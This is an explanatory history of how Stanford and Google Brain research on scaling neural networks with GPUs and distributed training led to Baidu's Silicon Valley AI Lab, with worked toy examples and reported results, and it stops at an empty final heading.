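# The Stanford and Google Brain origins of Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab

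## The people, the machines and the basic terms

Baidu, the company that runs China's leading search engine, opened its Silicon Valley AI Lab (SVAIL) in Sunnyvale, California, in May 2014. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had founded Google's deep learning team, took charge of all Baidu's research, and his former student Adam Coates ran the new lab. Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers. SVAIL worked from the idea that these networks improve with size and more training data, and that supercomputing methods could make this affordable. Ng, Coates and their colleagues had already spent about five years on this idea, first with graphics chips at Stanford, then in Google's data centres, then at Stanford again with a small cluster of linked graphics chips. At Baidu, the lab applied it to a speech recogniser called Deep Speech.

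### What training a network involves

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters (newspapers of the time often called them "connections"). Training changes those numbers a little at a time until the formula's output comes close to the right answers.

A toy network with six parameters is enough to show every step. It has two inputs, two units in the middle, called neurons, and one output. Each neuron multiplies each input by a parameter and adds up the results, and the output does the same with the values of the two neurons. (Real networks also apply a simple non-linear function after each sum, for instance replacing negative values with zero. All the sums here are positive, so that function would change nothing.)

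Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2 and the right answer is 3. Neuron A has the parameters 0.5 and 0.25, so its value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. Neuron B has the parameters 1 and 0.5, so its value is 2. The output's parameters are 1 and 0.5, so its value is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, which is too low by 1.

Calculus now gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. With half the squared error as the measure, the slopes are −1 and −2 for neuron A's parameters, −0.5 and −1 for neuron B's, and −1 and −2 for the output's. All six are negative, meaning that raising any of the parameters would reduce the error. The training program moves each one a small step against its slope:

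new *w* = *w* − *ηg*

where *w* is the parameter, *g* its slope and *η* the step size, or learning rate. With *η* = 0.05 the output's parameters become 1.05 and 0.6, the other four shift in the same way, and the network's output rises from 2 to about 2.59. One step has removed more than half of the error on this example.

One example is a poor guide to what would help on all the others, so training programs usually average the gradient over a small group of examples, called a mini-batch, and make one step per group. They repeat this for each mini-batch in the data, often for days. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used mini-batches of 192 examples in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*.

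The toy example included the right answer, called a label. Much of the early work at Stanford and Google instead used unsupervised feature learning, in which the system has to find useful patterns in unlabelled data. One common method uses the same gradient step but treats the input itself as the right answer. The network must rebuild an image from the values of its neurons, with a penalty if too many of them are active at once. This pushes training towards reusable parts, such as pen strokes if the images show handwriting.

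### Why a graphics chip suits the work

If the four parameters of neurons A and B form a two-by-two grid, *W*, and the examples in a mini-batch form the columns of a second grid, *X*, then the matrix product *WX* contains the value of every neuron for every example. Calculating the gradient, which runs backwards from the error to the parameters, also involves multiplying matrices. So most of the arithmetic in training a large network is matrix multiplication.

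Each entry in a matrix product can be computed independently of the others, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can compute thousands at once. An ordinary processor (CPU) has few cores, and much of the chip is taken up by caches and the control logic needed for programs with many branches. A graphics processing unit (GPU) uses far more of its transistors for arithmetic. The Nvidia card that Raina and colleagues used had 240 small cores, while the CPU in the same machine had two. The rules for which instructions and memory access patterns run fast are stricter on a GPU, so programmers have to adapt their algorithms.

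GPUs allow bigger networks and also run them most efficiently, because small matrices leave most of a GPU's cores idle. Raina and colleagues got their largest speed-ups on their largest networks.

Moving data to and from the GPU can cancel the gain. On the Stanford machine, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic took 0.5% of that time, and copying the numbers between the computer's main memory and the GPU's memory took the rest. The remedy was to keep all the parameters in the GPU's memory throughout training and to bring in examples only occasionally, in large chunks. But the card had only 1 gigabyte of memory, and a network too large to fit needs either constant copying or a second GPU.

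### Splitting one network over several machines

There are two basic ways to divide the work among processors. In data parallelism, each processor holds a full copy of the network and works on different examples. If two processors train the toy network this way, each stores all six parameters. One works on the example above while the other works on a new one. Each computes its own six slopes, then they exchange these and both apply the average, so the two copies stay identical. Each processor sends and receives six numbers per step, however many examples it worked through in that step.

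In model parallelism, each processor holds a different part of one network, and all of them work on the same examples. Processor 1 now stores neuron A, with its two incoming parameters and the one that links it to the output. Processor 2 stores neuron B and its three parameters. Given the inputs 1 and 2, each processor calculates that its neuron contributes 1 to the output. The processors must swap these two numbers before either has the output (2) and the error (−1). Each can then calculate its own three slopes with no further messages.

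This halves the memory each processor needs and cuts the traffic from six numbers per example to one. But the swap happens in the middle of the calculation, and both processors sit idle until it finishes. A network with more layers has more of these pauses.

How the neurons are connected also affects how much data the machines must exchange. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, a great many values have to cross between machines. If each neuron connects only to a small patch of an image, the processors can divide the image into tiles and exchange only the values near the tiles' edges. The large image networks that Google and Stanford built in 2012 and 2013 had local connections of this kind.

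Both toy examples use synchronous training, in which all processors finish a step before the parameters change. One slow machine therefore delays the rest, and one broken machine can stop them. With thousands of machines, some are always slow or broken. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes the alternative that Google Brain adopted, asynchronous training. Each copy of the network sends its gradient to a central store of parameters when it is ready, collects the latest values and carries on.

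The drawback is that gradients go stale. Processor 2 may compute its gradients while the output's parameters are 1 and 0.5, but by the time its message arrives, processor 1 has already moved them to 1.05 and 0.6. The program then applies a correction meant for the old values to the new ones. Dean and colleagues conceded that there was little theory to show this was safe for neural networks, but it worked very well in their experiments.

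How long machines take to share data during training depends on the link between them. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of data parallelism with 250 million parameters, which fill 1 gigabyte, or 8 gigabits. Their GPU code could compute a gradient in milliseconds per image, but sending the parameters to another machine over common Ethernet, at one gigabit a second, would take at least 8 seconds.

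The comparison is a little unfair, because a processor would work through a whole mini-batch before sending anything. But if each image took 5 milliseconds, the arithmetic for a mini-batch of 96 would still take only about half a second. The GPU would be idle more than 90% of the time unless the program could do the copying and the arithmetic at the same time.

Supercomputer builders had faced this problem long before. High-performance computing (HPC) combines carefully tuned code with fast links so that many processors can work as one machine. The Stanford group bought Infiniband, a type of HPC network hardware with a top speed of 56 gigabits a second. At that speed, the same gigabyte would take about a seventh of a second to transfer. Infiniband also delivers small messages within microseconds, which can matter as much as capacity for model parallelism, because the processors pause often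 to exchange data.

### The people and the dates

Ng and Coates have done research together since 2002, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014). At the time, Coates was a computer science student at Stanford who had built remote-controlled helicopters at school, and Ng had a project that used machine learning to fly them. Coates finished a doctoral thesis on unsupervised feature learning in 2012, stayed in Ng's lab as a postdoctoral researcher, and followed him to Baidu.

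Bryan Catanzaro joined SVAIL from Nvidia in 2014. As a graduate student at Berkeley in 2006, he tried CUDA, Nvidia's new GPU programming system, and found that one piece of his machine-learning code ran about 200 times faster than on a single CPU thread. In Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview recorded in January 2026, he recalled that when he presented GPU training at a leading machine-learning conference in 2008, a couple of people asked him why he was there. He was working at Nvidia when he co-wrote the 2013 paper with Coates and Ng. He returned to Nvidia in 2016 to build a research lab after, he said, running into limits on what he could do in California for a Chinese company. NVIDIA's *Hear From Industry Visionaries That Were at GTC 2026* lists him as the company's vice president of applied deep learning research.

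The main dates are these:

- 2008–09: Ng's Stanford group takes up GPUs. Its papers of 2009 include the one by Raina, Madhavan and Ng and another, with Coates as first author, on detecting objects in images.
- 2010–11: Ng proposes to Google's leaders that the company train neural networks on vast amounts of data and computing power, as TIME later reported. Google accepts, and in 2011 Ng helps to set up Google Brain, where he works with Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado. Their software, DistBelief, trains a network on 16,000 processor cores, and it learns to pick out cats in unlabelled images from YouTube.
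- 2012–13: Coates, Ng, Catanzaro and three others build and describe the COTS HPC system, a Stanford cluster of 64 commercial off-the-shelf GPUs in 16 servers.
- 16 May 2014: Baidu names Ng chief scientist and opens its Sunnyvale office.
- 22 March 2017: Ng announces his resignation, as Fortune's *Baidu Chief Scientist Andrew Ng Resigns from China Search Giant* (2017) reported the same day. He was to leave the following month, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu’s chief scientist resigns, in a setback for company’s AI push*.
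- September 2017: Coates's departure becomes public. Y Combinator (2017) still introduced him as SVAIL's director in a podcast of 11 August. SiliconANGLE's *Baidu loses the director of its Silicon Valley AI lab* (2017), dated 13 September, relied on a change to his LinkedIn profile and an unnamed insider, so the exact day is uncertain.

The size of Baidu's commitment in 2014 is easy to overstate. The figures usually quoted, $300 million and up to 200 employees, come from *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup* (San Jose Mercury News, 2014), which attributed them to the company. Baidu's press release (2014) includes neither. Three months later, MIT Technology Review reported that the $300 million was for five years and covered both the lab and a development office on the same floor, and that Ng hoped to have 70 researchers and engineers in the lab itself by the end of 2015. The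 200 was therefore probably a ceiling for the whole site.

SVAIL was one of three Baidu research labs under Ng, alongside the Beijing Deep Learning Lab and the Beijing Big Data Lab. By the end of his three years at Baidu, he led an AI group of 1,300 people. SVAIL was in part a relaunch, with new leaders and a wider search for staff, of a small office Baidu had opened in Cupertino in 2013 with about 30 senior engineers and scientists.

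The history of the lab's approach involves two technical disputes and a question of credit. The first dispute is whether progress comes mainly from larger networks and more data or from better algorithms. Coates had doubts about size alone. Five days after the lab opened, he told Simonite (2014), in *Three Questions with the Man Leading Baidu’s New AI Effort*, that a much larger network had not necessarily given his team a better cat detector. The second dispute is whether to train large networks on thousands of ordinary processor cores or on a few dozen GPUs with fast links between them. The question of credit is how much of SVAIL's work came out of Stanford and Google Brain and how much came from other places, including Baidu's Beijing lab, which was training networks on simpler GPU clusters before Ng arrived.

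## Bigger models or better algorithms

When Raina and colleagues set out in 2009 to train networks with 100 million parameters, they argued from an analogy with language research, without measurements showing that networks of that size would work better. In spelling correction and language modelling (estimating how likely a sequence of words is), simple older models had beaten newer, more complex ones because researchers could train the simple models on orders of magnitude more text. The Stanford group thought neural networks might improve in the same way if training became faster. The analogy was only partial, because the language researchers had added data to simple models, while the Stanford group also wanted much bigger models.

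### A hundred million parameters on one graphics card

The group chose deep belief networks, which several laboratories were then using. The networks in four recent papers had between 1.6 million parameters, for handwritten digits, and 3.8 million, for faces. Raina and colleagues admitted that the comparison was rough, since the earlier researchers may not have built the largest networks they could.

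A deep belief network learns from unlabelled data, one layer at a time. The program feeds a real example to a layer and notes which inputs and neurons are active together. The layer then generates its own imitation of the example, and the program takes the same notes again. Each parameter *w*, which links an input *x* to a neuron *h*, changes by

*η* × (average of *xh* for real examples − average of *xh* for imitations)

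where *η* is the learning rate. Once the imitations have the same statistics as the real examples, the two averages cancel out and the parameter stops changing.

Each update depends on the one before, so the group doubted that it could hand different examples to different machines and add up the results later. It split the work inside each update instead. With the parameters held in its own memory, the GPU gave each example to one group of cores, where each thread (a single stream of instructions) handled one neuron. These are the times for one million examples:

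| Parameters in the layer | Two CPU cores | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13 times |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73 times |

The baseline was the dual-core processor in the same desktop machine. The group ran it with the faster of two highly optimised maths libraries, so the test fairly represented what a student could do at a desk, but not what a large server could do. Using two cores instead of one cut the time for the largest layer by 44%, and more cores would presumably have narrowed the gap further.

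The 73-fold figure also does not apply to the 100-million-parameter network. To reach that size, the group connected each neuron to only a small patch of the image, which meant using many small matrices instead of a few large ones. Layers of this kind ran about 10 times faster. That was still enough to train a four-layer network with 96 million parameters, and the group said it cut the training time for a network of about that size from several weeks to around a day. All of these experiments measured speed, not whether the bigger network was better at recognising anything.

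### The chart behind Google Brain

Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) provided the evidence on accuracy a year later, in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*. Most researchers in unsupervised feature learning were inventing new algorithms, but the three took existing ones and varied almost everything else. They did most of their tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) of ten kinds of object.

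Their program cut random patches, six pixels square, out of the training images and evened out the brightness and contrast. In half of the tests it also "whitened" the patches, which removes the correlations between pixels. A learning algorithm then turned the patches into a set of features, such as edges at various angles. Next, the program moved across each image one pixel at a time, recorded how strongly each feature was present, and added up the values in each quarter of the image. With 1,600 features, this gave 6,400 numbers per image. The program used labels only in the last step, to train a simple linear classifier to sort images into the ten classes based on those numbers.

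The algorithm that did best was also one of the simplest. K-means sorts the patches into *K* groups, so that each patch is close to the average of its group, and these averages (centroids) serve as the features. In the "hard" version, the program records only which centroid is nearest to a new patch. In the "triangle" version, the value of feature *k* is

*f*<sub>*k*</sub> = max(0, *μ* − *z*<sub>*k*</sub>)

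where *z*<sub>*k*</sub> is the distance from the patch to centroid *k* and *μ* is the average distance to all the centroids. If the distances to four centroids are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5 and the features are 3, 1, 0 and 0. The program keeps some information about every centroid that is closer than average.

The chart plots accuracy on images held back from training against the number of features, from 100 to 1,600. Its ten lines show five methods, each with and without whitening. The methods were the two versions of K-means, sparse autoencoders (networks that rebuild their input), sparse restricted Boltzmann machines (the layers of a deep belief network) and Gaussian mixtures, another way of grouping data. The Gaussian lines stop at 800 features because training beyond that was often difficult and always extremely slow. All the methods generally did better with more features, and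 triangle K-means with whitening did best.

On the separate test images, K-means with 1,600 features scored 77.9%, slightly below the 78.9% of an earlier two-layer network. Coates and colleagues then simply raised the number of features to 4,000 and reached 79.6%, better than any previously published result.

In the 2020 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Andrew Ng*, Ng said this chart gave him the conviction to propose, with Sebastian Thrun, the project that became Google Brain. In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, a 2024 letter to readers of his newsletter, he called the chart his main reason for starting the team and for making scale its first goal.

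Researchers usually chose the size of a network by what their computers could handle, then compared algorithms at that size. If a fast algorithm with many features can beat a sophisticated one with few, these comparisons may favor the wrong algorithm, and it makes sense to choose algorithms partly by how large they can be made. Several quite different methods in the chart improved as features were added, which suggests that the effect was not peculiar to one of them. Coates and colleagues' explanation was that each feature is a different non-linear view of the image, and that with enough of these views a simple classifier can separate the classes more easily, however the program learned the features.

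### The advice to work on algorithms

Ng says that he made this bet against the advice of people he respected. According to his 2024 letter, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio told him around 2008 to focus on inventing algorithms rather than bet on scaling. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Ng described well-meaning senior friends, unnamed, who urged him to work on network architectures (how a network's layers and connections are arranged) and called scale a bad career move. Two years after the podcast, he told Strickland in *Andrew Ng*, an interview for IEEE Spectrum, that one very senior person had warned him that starting Google Brain would hurt his career. Another thought that programming GPUs with CUDA was too much work. Ng persuaded the second person but not the first.

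Bengio does not appear to have published his own account of the 2008 conversation, but his general outlook makes the advice easy to understand. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he describes working on the hypothesis that a few simple principles may explain intelligence, much as in physics. If so, the main job is to find those principles, and training a huge network on the wrong ones could waste a great deal of money.

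It was also sensible advice at the time. In 2008 the chart was still two years away, and the GPU work could show only that training was faster. Even the chart's paper contains good evidence for Bengio's side. With 1,600 features, hard K-means scored 68.6% on the test images and triangle K-means scored 77.9%. The two versions learn their centroids the same way and differ only in the formula that turns distances into features. Changing that formula gained 9.3 percentage points without adding any features, while going from 1,600 features to 4,000 gained 1.7 points. Whitening, which also adds no features, was crucial for K-means.

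So the winning algorithm was "plain" only in how it learned, and a good part of its success came from choices that an advocate of better algorithms could fairly claim. The Stanford group varied in how much weight it gave to the algorithm. In the 2010 workshop version, Coates and colleagues wrote that the number of features and similar factors may be "as important" as the learning algorithm or the depth of the network. A year later the abstract said "more important", although the conclusion kept the weaker wording. Ng took a middle position in *Deep Learning*, a set of slides from 2012 or soon after, saying that the specific algorithm matters but algorithms able to handle many features have a big advantage.

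### How much the chart could support

The networks on the chart were tiny. A six-by-six colour patch contains 108 numbers, so 1,600 features need about 173,000 parameters, and the final classifier adds another 64,000. The network that Google Brain trained on YouTube images in 2012 had 1.15 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many. The chart covers only a 16-fold range of sizes, so Ng could not tell from it whether the lines would keep rising up to the size of Google Brain's network, or on larger images.

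The chart also varies only the size of the model. The training images stay the same along every line, so the chart is not evidence that more data helps. In Ng's slides, it comes a few pages after a graph from the language research that Raina's group had drawn on. That graph appears with a slogan to the effect that the most data beats the best algorithm. The claim that bigger models help is separate from the claim that more data helps, and a bigger model with the same data can behave very differently from a bigger model with more data.

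Computation rises with the number of features, but the chart does not measure it. A different test in the same paper comes closer. When the program moved across the image two pixels at a time instead of one, it had about a quarter as many positions to process, and accuracy fell by 3 points or more. The extra computation from smaller steps therefore improved accuracy without adding features. Enlarging the patches from 6 pixels to 12 also required more computation for each feature, but the results were similar or worse. Based on these experiments, Coates and colleagues advised using spare computing power for more features and smaller steps rather than larger patches.

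The chart provides no evidence about depth, since every network in it has a single layer of features. This is a little odd for the founding document of a deep learning team. Coates and colleagues were showing how much one could do without depth, and Ng used their result to argue for making deep networks larger. He may have had other reasons for believing in depth.

An upward trend and a plausible explanation were still enough to justify a bigger experiment, and Google could afford one. But they did not establish a general rule for how performance grows with size. SVAIL later tried to measure that relationship directly.

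### The wrong algorithm at the right scale

Ng said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Google Brain made a big mistake early on by putting too much effort into unsupervised learning and too little into learning from labelled examples. He traced this partly to a conversation around 2005 with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, who sketched an argument on a napkin. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> connections, and a person lives for roughly 10<sup>9</sup> seconds (about 30 years). If each connection stores just one bit, the brain must learn 10<sup>14</sup> ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> = 100,000 bits every second. Parents can't supply labels at anything like that rate, so most learning must come from unlabelled experience.

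Ng himself calls the argument crude and says it has many problems. One is the assumption that a person has to learn every connection and inherits none. Another is that, even if the argument were right about brains, unsupervised learning might not have been the best way to train the networks of 2010. Ng still thinks unsupervised learning is important, and says the mistake was in the timing.

There was a hint of this in the 2011 results. Coates and colleagues also tested their system on STL-10, an image collection that should have been ideal for unsupervised feature learning because it had plenty of unlabelled pictures but only 100 labelled training examples per class. The system scored 51.5%, well above the 31.8% the classifier managed on raw pixels but far below its results on CIFAR-10. The researchers concluded that their method was strongest with large labelled training sets.

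The admission matters for the dispute because choosing between labelled and unlabelled learning means choosing an algorithm. Ng's group was right that scale would help but wrong about what to scale, and a critic in 2008 could have warned of roughly this danger. Ng's verdict on the language models of 2020 also partly supports both sides, since he credited both scale and a new architecture, the transformer.

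All of these accounts are recollections by someone whose view prevailed, given at least ten years after the events. Researchers who ignored good advice and failed have fewer occasions to describe it. Some details can be corroborated. Ng recalls in his 2024 letter that Ian Goodfellow, then an undergraduate, built the group's first GPU server in his dorm room, and Raina and colleagues thanked Goodfellow in 2009 for helping to assemble their hardware. The slides confirm that Ng was using the chart to argue for scale by about 2012. But Ng is the only source for the private warnings. He also had at least one powerful ally. In *Jensen Huang's Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's IPO*, Ng (2026) remembers that Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, welcomed the early push for GPUs and gave resources to Ng's teams at Stanford and Google.

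### Ng and Bengio on scale today

Ng no longer treats scale as the answer to most problems. In 2022 he told Strickland that scaling up "still has steam in it" but does not work in industries without giant data sets, where a manufacturer may have 50 pictures of a defect. The following year he told TIME that scaling up existing transformers would not be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at any intellectual task, and that getting there would take further technical breakthroughs.

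In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter of 17 December, Ng (2025) described progress as piecemeal. Laboratories had used up most of the open web, he wrote, and now had to find or generate data for one subject after another and build simulated environments where models could practise particular tasks. He still expected rapid improvement. In *Understanding the AI Bubble — If There Is One*, another letter from around that time, he welcomed the money going into bigger models but called it the riskiest part of AI investment, partly because better algorithms and hardware make a given level of ability cheaper to reach every year. In February 2026 he still put AGI decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*.

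Progress since then has been faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months and found that both superforecasters and AI experts had been too cautious. He lists four drivers that have all kept working: pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of data), reinforcement learning, giving models more computation when they answer, and the software that turns models into agents. Pretraining is the closest to what Ng's group meant by scale. The others depend on new methods as well as more computing power, so it remains unclear how much of the progress is due to size.

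Bengio has continued to look for something beyond scale. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an undated short piece for Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, he granted that recent advances had come largely by "brute force", but he believed something was still missing and hoped for networks that can reason. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he proposed changing the training objective. His system would learn to estimate how probable statements in ordinary language are, given the evidence. Its core would be a predictor with no goals of its own, trained without reinforcement learning. This proposal also calls for a different algorithm, but his main concern is now whether people can trust the system to be honest.

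## Thousands of ordinary processors or a few linked GPUs

Between 2011 and 2013, Ng helped build two systems for training large networks, one at Google with 1,000 ordinary servers and one at Stanford with 16 servers containing a total of 64 GPUs. The Stanford system trained a network several times larger in about the same time.

### Google's thousand servers

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), Le, Ranzato and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabelled images. Earlier work on such images had mostly found simple features such as edges. The team suspected that this was partly because researchers kept shrinking their networks and data to finish training in a practical time. So they built a nine-layer network with about a billion parameters and trained it to reconstruct 200-by-200-pixel frames, one from each of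 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 16,000 processor cores.

DistBelief split each copy of the network across 169 machines and ran five copies at once, each on its own fifth of the images. The copies used 845 of the 1,000 machines. The others presumably included the parameter servers, which formed a central store that the five copies updated independently.

Le and colleagues chose this asynchronous scheme because a slow machine would delay only its own copy of the model. But each copy ran on 169 machines, which had to wait for one another. Dean and colleagues measured how much such waiting slowed training. A network with 1.7 billion parameters ran just over 12 times faster on 81 machines than on one, about 15% of the ideal speed-up. A fully connected speech network with 42 million parameters ran fastest on eight machines, at 2.2 times the speed of one, and adding more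 machines slowed it down.

They also had to cope with stale gradients. They began training with a single copy and added the others later, and they gave each parameter its own step size, using a method called Adagrad:

*η* = *γ* / √(*g*<sub>1</sub>² + *g*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *g*<sub>*K*</sub>²)

where *γ* is a constant and the *g*'s are all the slopes computed for that parameter so far. If these were 3 and 4, the step size is *γ*/5. Parameters with a history of steep slopes therefore move more cautiously. Dean and colleagues guessed that this was why the method coped so well with out-of-date corrections.

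To test the YouTube network, Le and colleagues showed it 37,000 images, about a third of them faces, and searched for the single neuron whose value best separated faces from everything else. They had trained the network without labels but needed them to find this neuron, which was right 81.7% of the time. Answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%, but a better baseline is the best of 100,000 simple filters sampled at random from the training images, which scored 74%. By that estimate, the deep network added about 8 percentage points. When the researchers removed every training image in which a standard program found a face, the best neuron's score fell to 72.5%, which is good evidence that the network had learned from the faces.

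Dean and colleagues gave limited memory as the reason Google didn't use GPUs. A GPU typically had less than 6 gigabytes, and the speed-up was small for any network that did not fit. Researchers often shrank their data or networks to avoid constant copying to and from the GPU, which worked for speech but was less attractive for large images. With enough machines, DistBelief could also train a network that did fit faster than a GPU could, and it brought the speech network to the same accuracy in less than a tenth of the time. But the comparison was with one GPU, and Dean and colleagues put no limit on the number of ordinary machines.

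Google also had long experience building dependable services from large numbers of commodity components, according to Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*.

### Sixty-four GPUs working as one

In the 2013 COTS HPC paper, Coates and colleagues got around the memory limit by spreading one network over many GPUs. Their largest network had 11.2 billion parameters, which take up about 45 gigabytes, while each GPU had 4 gigabytes of memory. Divided evenly among 64 GPUs, the parameters take up only 0.7 gigabytes on each GPU.

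The group put four GPUs in each server, because a server with more than four, or perhaps eight, could not meet their demands for data, power and cooling. InfiniBand linked the servers, cutting the time to move a gigabyte from 8 seconds over common Ethernet to about 0.14 seconds at best. The software used MPI, a standard way for programs on a supercomputer to exchange messages. The group's version could send data directly between the memories of GPUs in different servers.

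Fast links between GPUs did not speed up the arithmetic inside each one. When a network's connections are local, most entries in its full parameter matrix are zero. Code for ordinary matrices multiplies those zeros unnecessarily, and general code for skipping them tends to be much slower. Coates and colleagues' first attempt reached 300 billion operations a second on GPUs capable of more than a trillion.

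They solved this by changing the network, grouping the neurons into blocks and connecting every neuron in a block to the same patch. In the 1.8-billion-parameter network, a first-layer block had 128 neurons, and its patch was 20 by 20 pixels in three colours, or 1,200 numbers. The next block's patch started four pixels further along. For each block, the program multiplied a 128-by-1,200 grid of parameters by a 1,200-by-96 grid holding that patch from 96 images. Neither grid had the gaps that caused the problem. The three main computations now ran at between 702 and 885 billion operations a second, not far below the 1,080 billion that the same GPU reached on an ordinary matrix product.

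The group then had to divide the images among the GPUs. With four GPUs, each takes a 100-by-100 quarter of the picture and computes the neurons that belong there. The parameters don't have to move between GPUs, but neurons near an inner edge need pixels from the neighbouring quarters. If their patches reach 10 pixels into those quarters, the GPU needs an area of 110 by 110, so it must fetch 2,100 pixels on top of its own 10,000. For 96 colour images, that is about 2.4 megabytes, which takes less than half a millisecond to transfer at Infiniband's top speed.

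Code for these exchanges is messy to write, especially when a patch spans several GPUs. Coates and colleagues hid nearly all of it behind a "distributed array". Each GPU's program declares the area it will fill with results and the area it needs to read. The software then sends each GPU any results it needs from the others, so the rest of the code can treat all its inputs as local.

All the GPUs worked on the same mini-batch, so there were no stale gradients. An update to the top third of the largest network took just under 0.6 seconds. At that rate, one pass through ten million images, or about 104,000 batches of 96, would take a little over 17 hours. The bottom third trained very quickly, so training the whole network, with two passes for each of the upper two thirds, would take roughly three days.

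### A larger network with worse detectors

Three servers were enough to repeat Google's main experiment in a couple of days, with a network of 1.8 billion parameters. These are the scores of the best single neuron in each Stanford network:

| Object | Guessing | 1.8 billion parameters | 11.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Upper bodies | 64.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
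| Cats | 64.7% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The smaller network scored higher than Google's 81.7% on faces, although the two groups used slightly different test images and training methods. The larger network did worse than the smaller one on all three objects. Coates and colleagues reported that they had not found a combination of algorithm and architecture that made good use of the extra size, and they thought new algorithms might be necessary. This result probably prompted Coates's 2014 remark about cat detectors.

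The test may put the larger network at a slight disadvantage, because it scores one neuron at a time and a network with more neurons could spread its information about cats over several of them. Both networks were also trained on the same 10 million images. Still, these were the only accuracy results for the 11-billion-parameter network, and they don't support the idea that size alone is enough.

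Coates and colleagues timed six networks, the smallest with 185 million parameters, on up to 64 GPUs. The large networks ran much faster with more GPUs, but the small ones gained little, presumably because each GPU had too little arithmetic to do between exchanges of data.

The price attracted the most attention. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) repeated figures from Wired, which put Google's equipment at around $1 million and Stanford's at around $20,000. The Stanford figure can hardly cover the full cluster, because its 64 GTX 680 gaming cards alone would have cost about $32,000 at their 2012 launch price of about $500 each. It more plausibly refers to the three-server system, which is also the right one to compare with Google's. On those figures, the Stanford hardware cost about one-fiftieth as much. Neither figure appears to include the programmers' time,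 and Coates and colleagues said that getting the best out of the hardware had taken significant effort.

### Two GPUs in one machine

By then, a much smaller system had already influenced the field more. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), at the University of Toronto, described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their network, later known as AlexNet, had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five to six days on two gaming GPUs in one computer. In that year's ImageNet competition, the right answer was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

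Like the Stanford group, the Toronto researchers had a network too large for one GPU. They split its neurons evenly between two GPUs, which exchanged data only at certain layers. But AlexNet was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small set of parameters at every position in the image. The Google and Stanford networks learned separate parameters for each position, which is a large part of why they had over a billion.

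AlexNet was strong evidence for using GPUs, but not for using clusters of them. It was a third the size of the smallest network that Coates and colleagues timed, so their cluster probably would not have sped up its training much. It also learned from labeled data, which Ng later said Google Brain had neglected.

Yann LeCun, by then head of AI research at Facebook, later discussed training on GPUs in The Next Platform's *Deep Learning Pioneer Pushing GPU Neural Network Limits*. He said that training on several GPUs in one machine worked very well and that his networks fitted on one machine, but that he had no way to share the training among many machines because "communication is the killer". The Stanford cluster did not solve this problem, because it ran a single copy of the network and relied on local connections to keep the messages small, whereas LeCun wanted data parallelism. He said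 that people at Baidu, Facebook, Google and Microsoft were all working on a solution.

### Google reconsiders asynchronous training

Researchers mainly from Google Brain re-examined DistBelief's use of asynchronous training in a study first released in 2016. One of them, Rajat Monga, had worked on DistBelief. In *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2017) first measured how stale the gradients were when 40 machines trained an 18-layer image network asynchronously. On average, other machines had changed the parameters about 14.5 times by the time a gradient for the top layer arrived, and 39 times for the bottom layer. The bottom layer's gradients were staler because a program reads the parameters from the bottom layer upwards and computes gradients from the top layer downwards, which leaves the longest gap between the two steps at the bottom layer.

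They then deliberately used old gradients to train a small network to read handwritten digits. Its error rate was 0.36% at best, 0.47% with gradients 20 updates old on average, and as high as 0.79% with gradients 50 updates old. When the gradients were more than about 15 updates old, training became so unstable that they needed special tricks to keep it going.

In synchronous training, fast machines have to wait for slow ones. With 100 machines, 98 gradients had arrived within two seconds in 80% of the steps, but all 100 had arrived by then in only 30%. The longest wait was 310 seconds. So Chen and colleagues used a few more machines than they needed. Once enough gradients had arrived, the program updated the parameters and discarded any gradients that came later. They estimated that with 100 machines, it was best to wait for 96.

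On the image network, synchronous training was only about half a percentage point more accurate than DistBelief's asynchronous method. It finished 3 hours later with 53 machines, but 6 hours sooner with 106 and 18 hours sooner with 212. Its speed advantage therefore grew with the number of machines, and clusters were getting bigger. The experiments don't show whether ordinary processors or GPUs are better, though by then Google Brain was measuring these delays on 100 GPUs.

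### How the largest models are trained now

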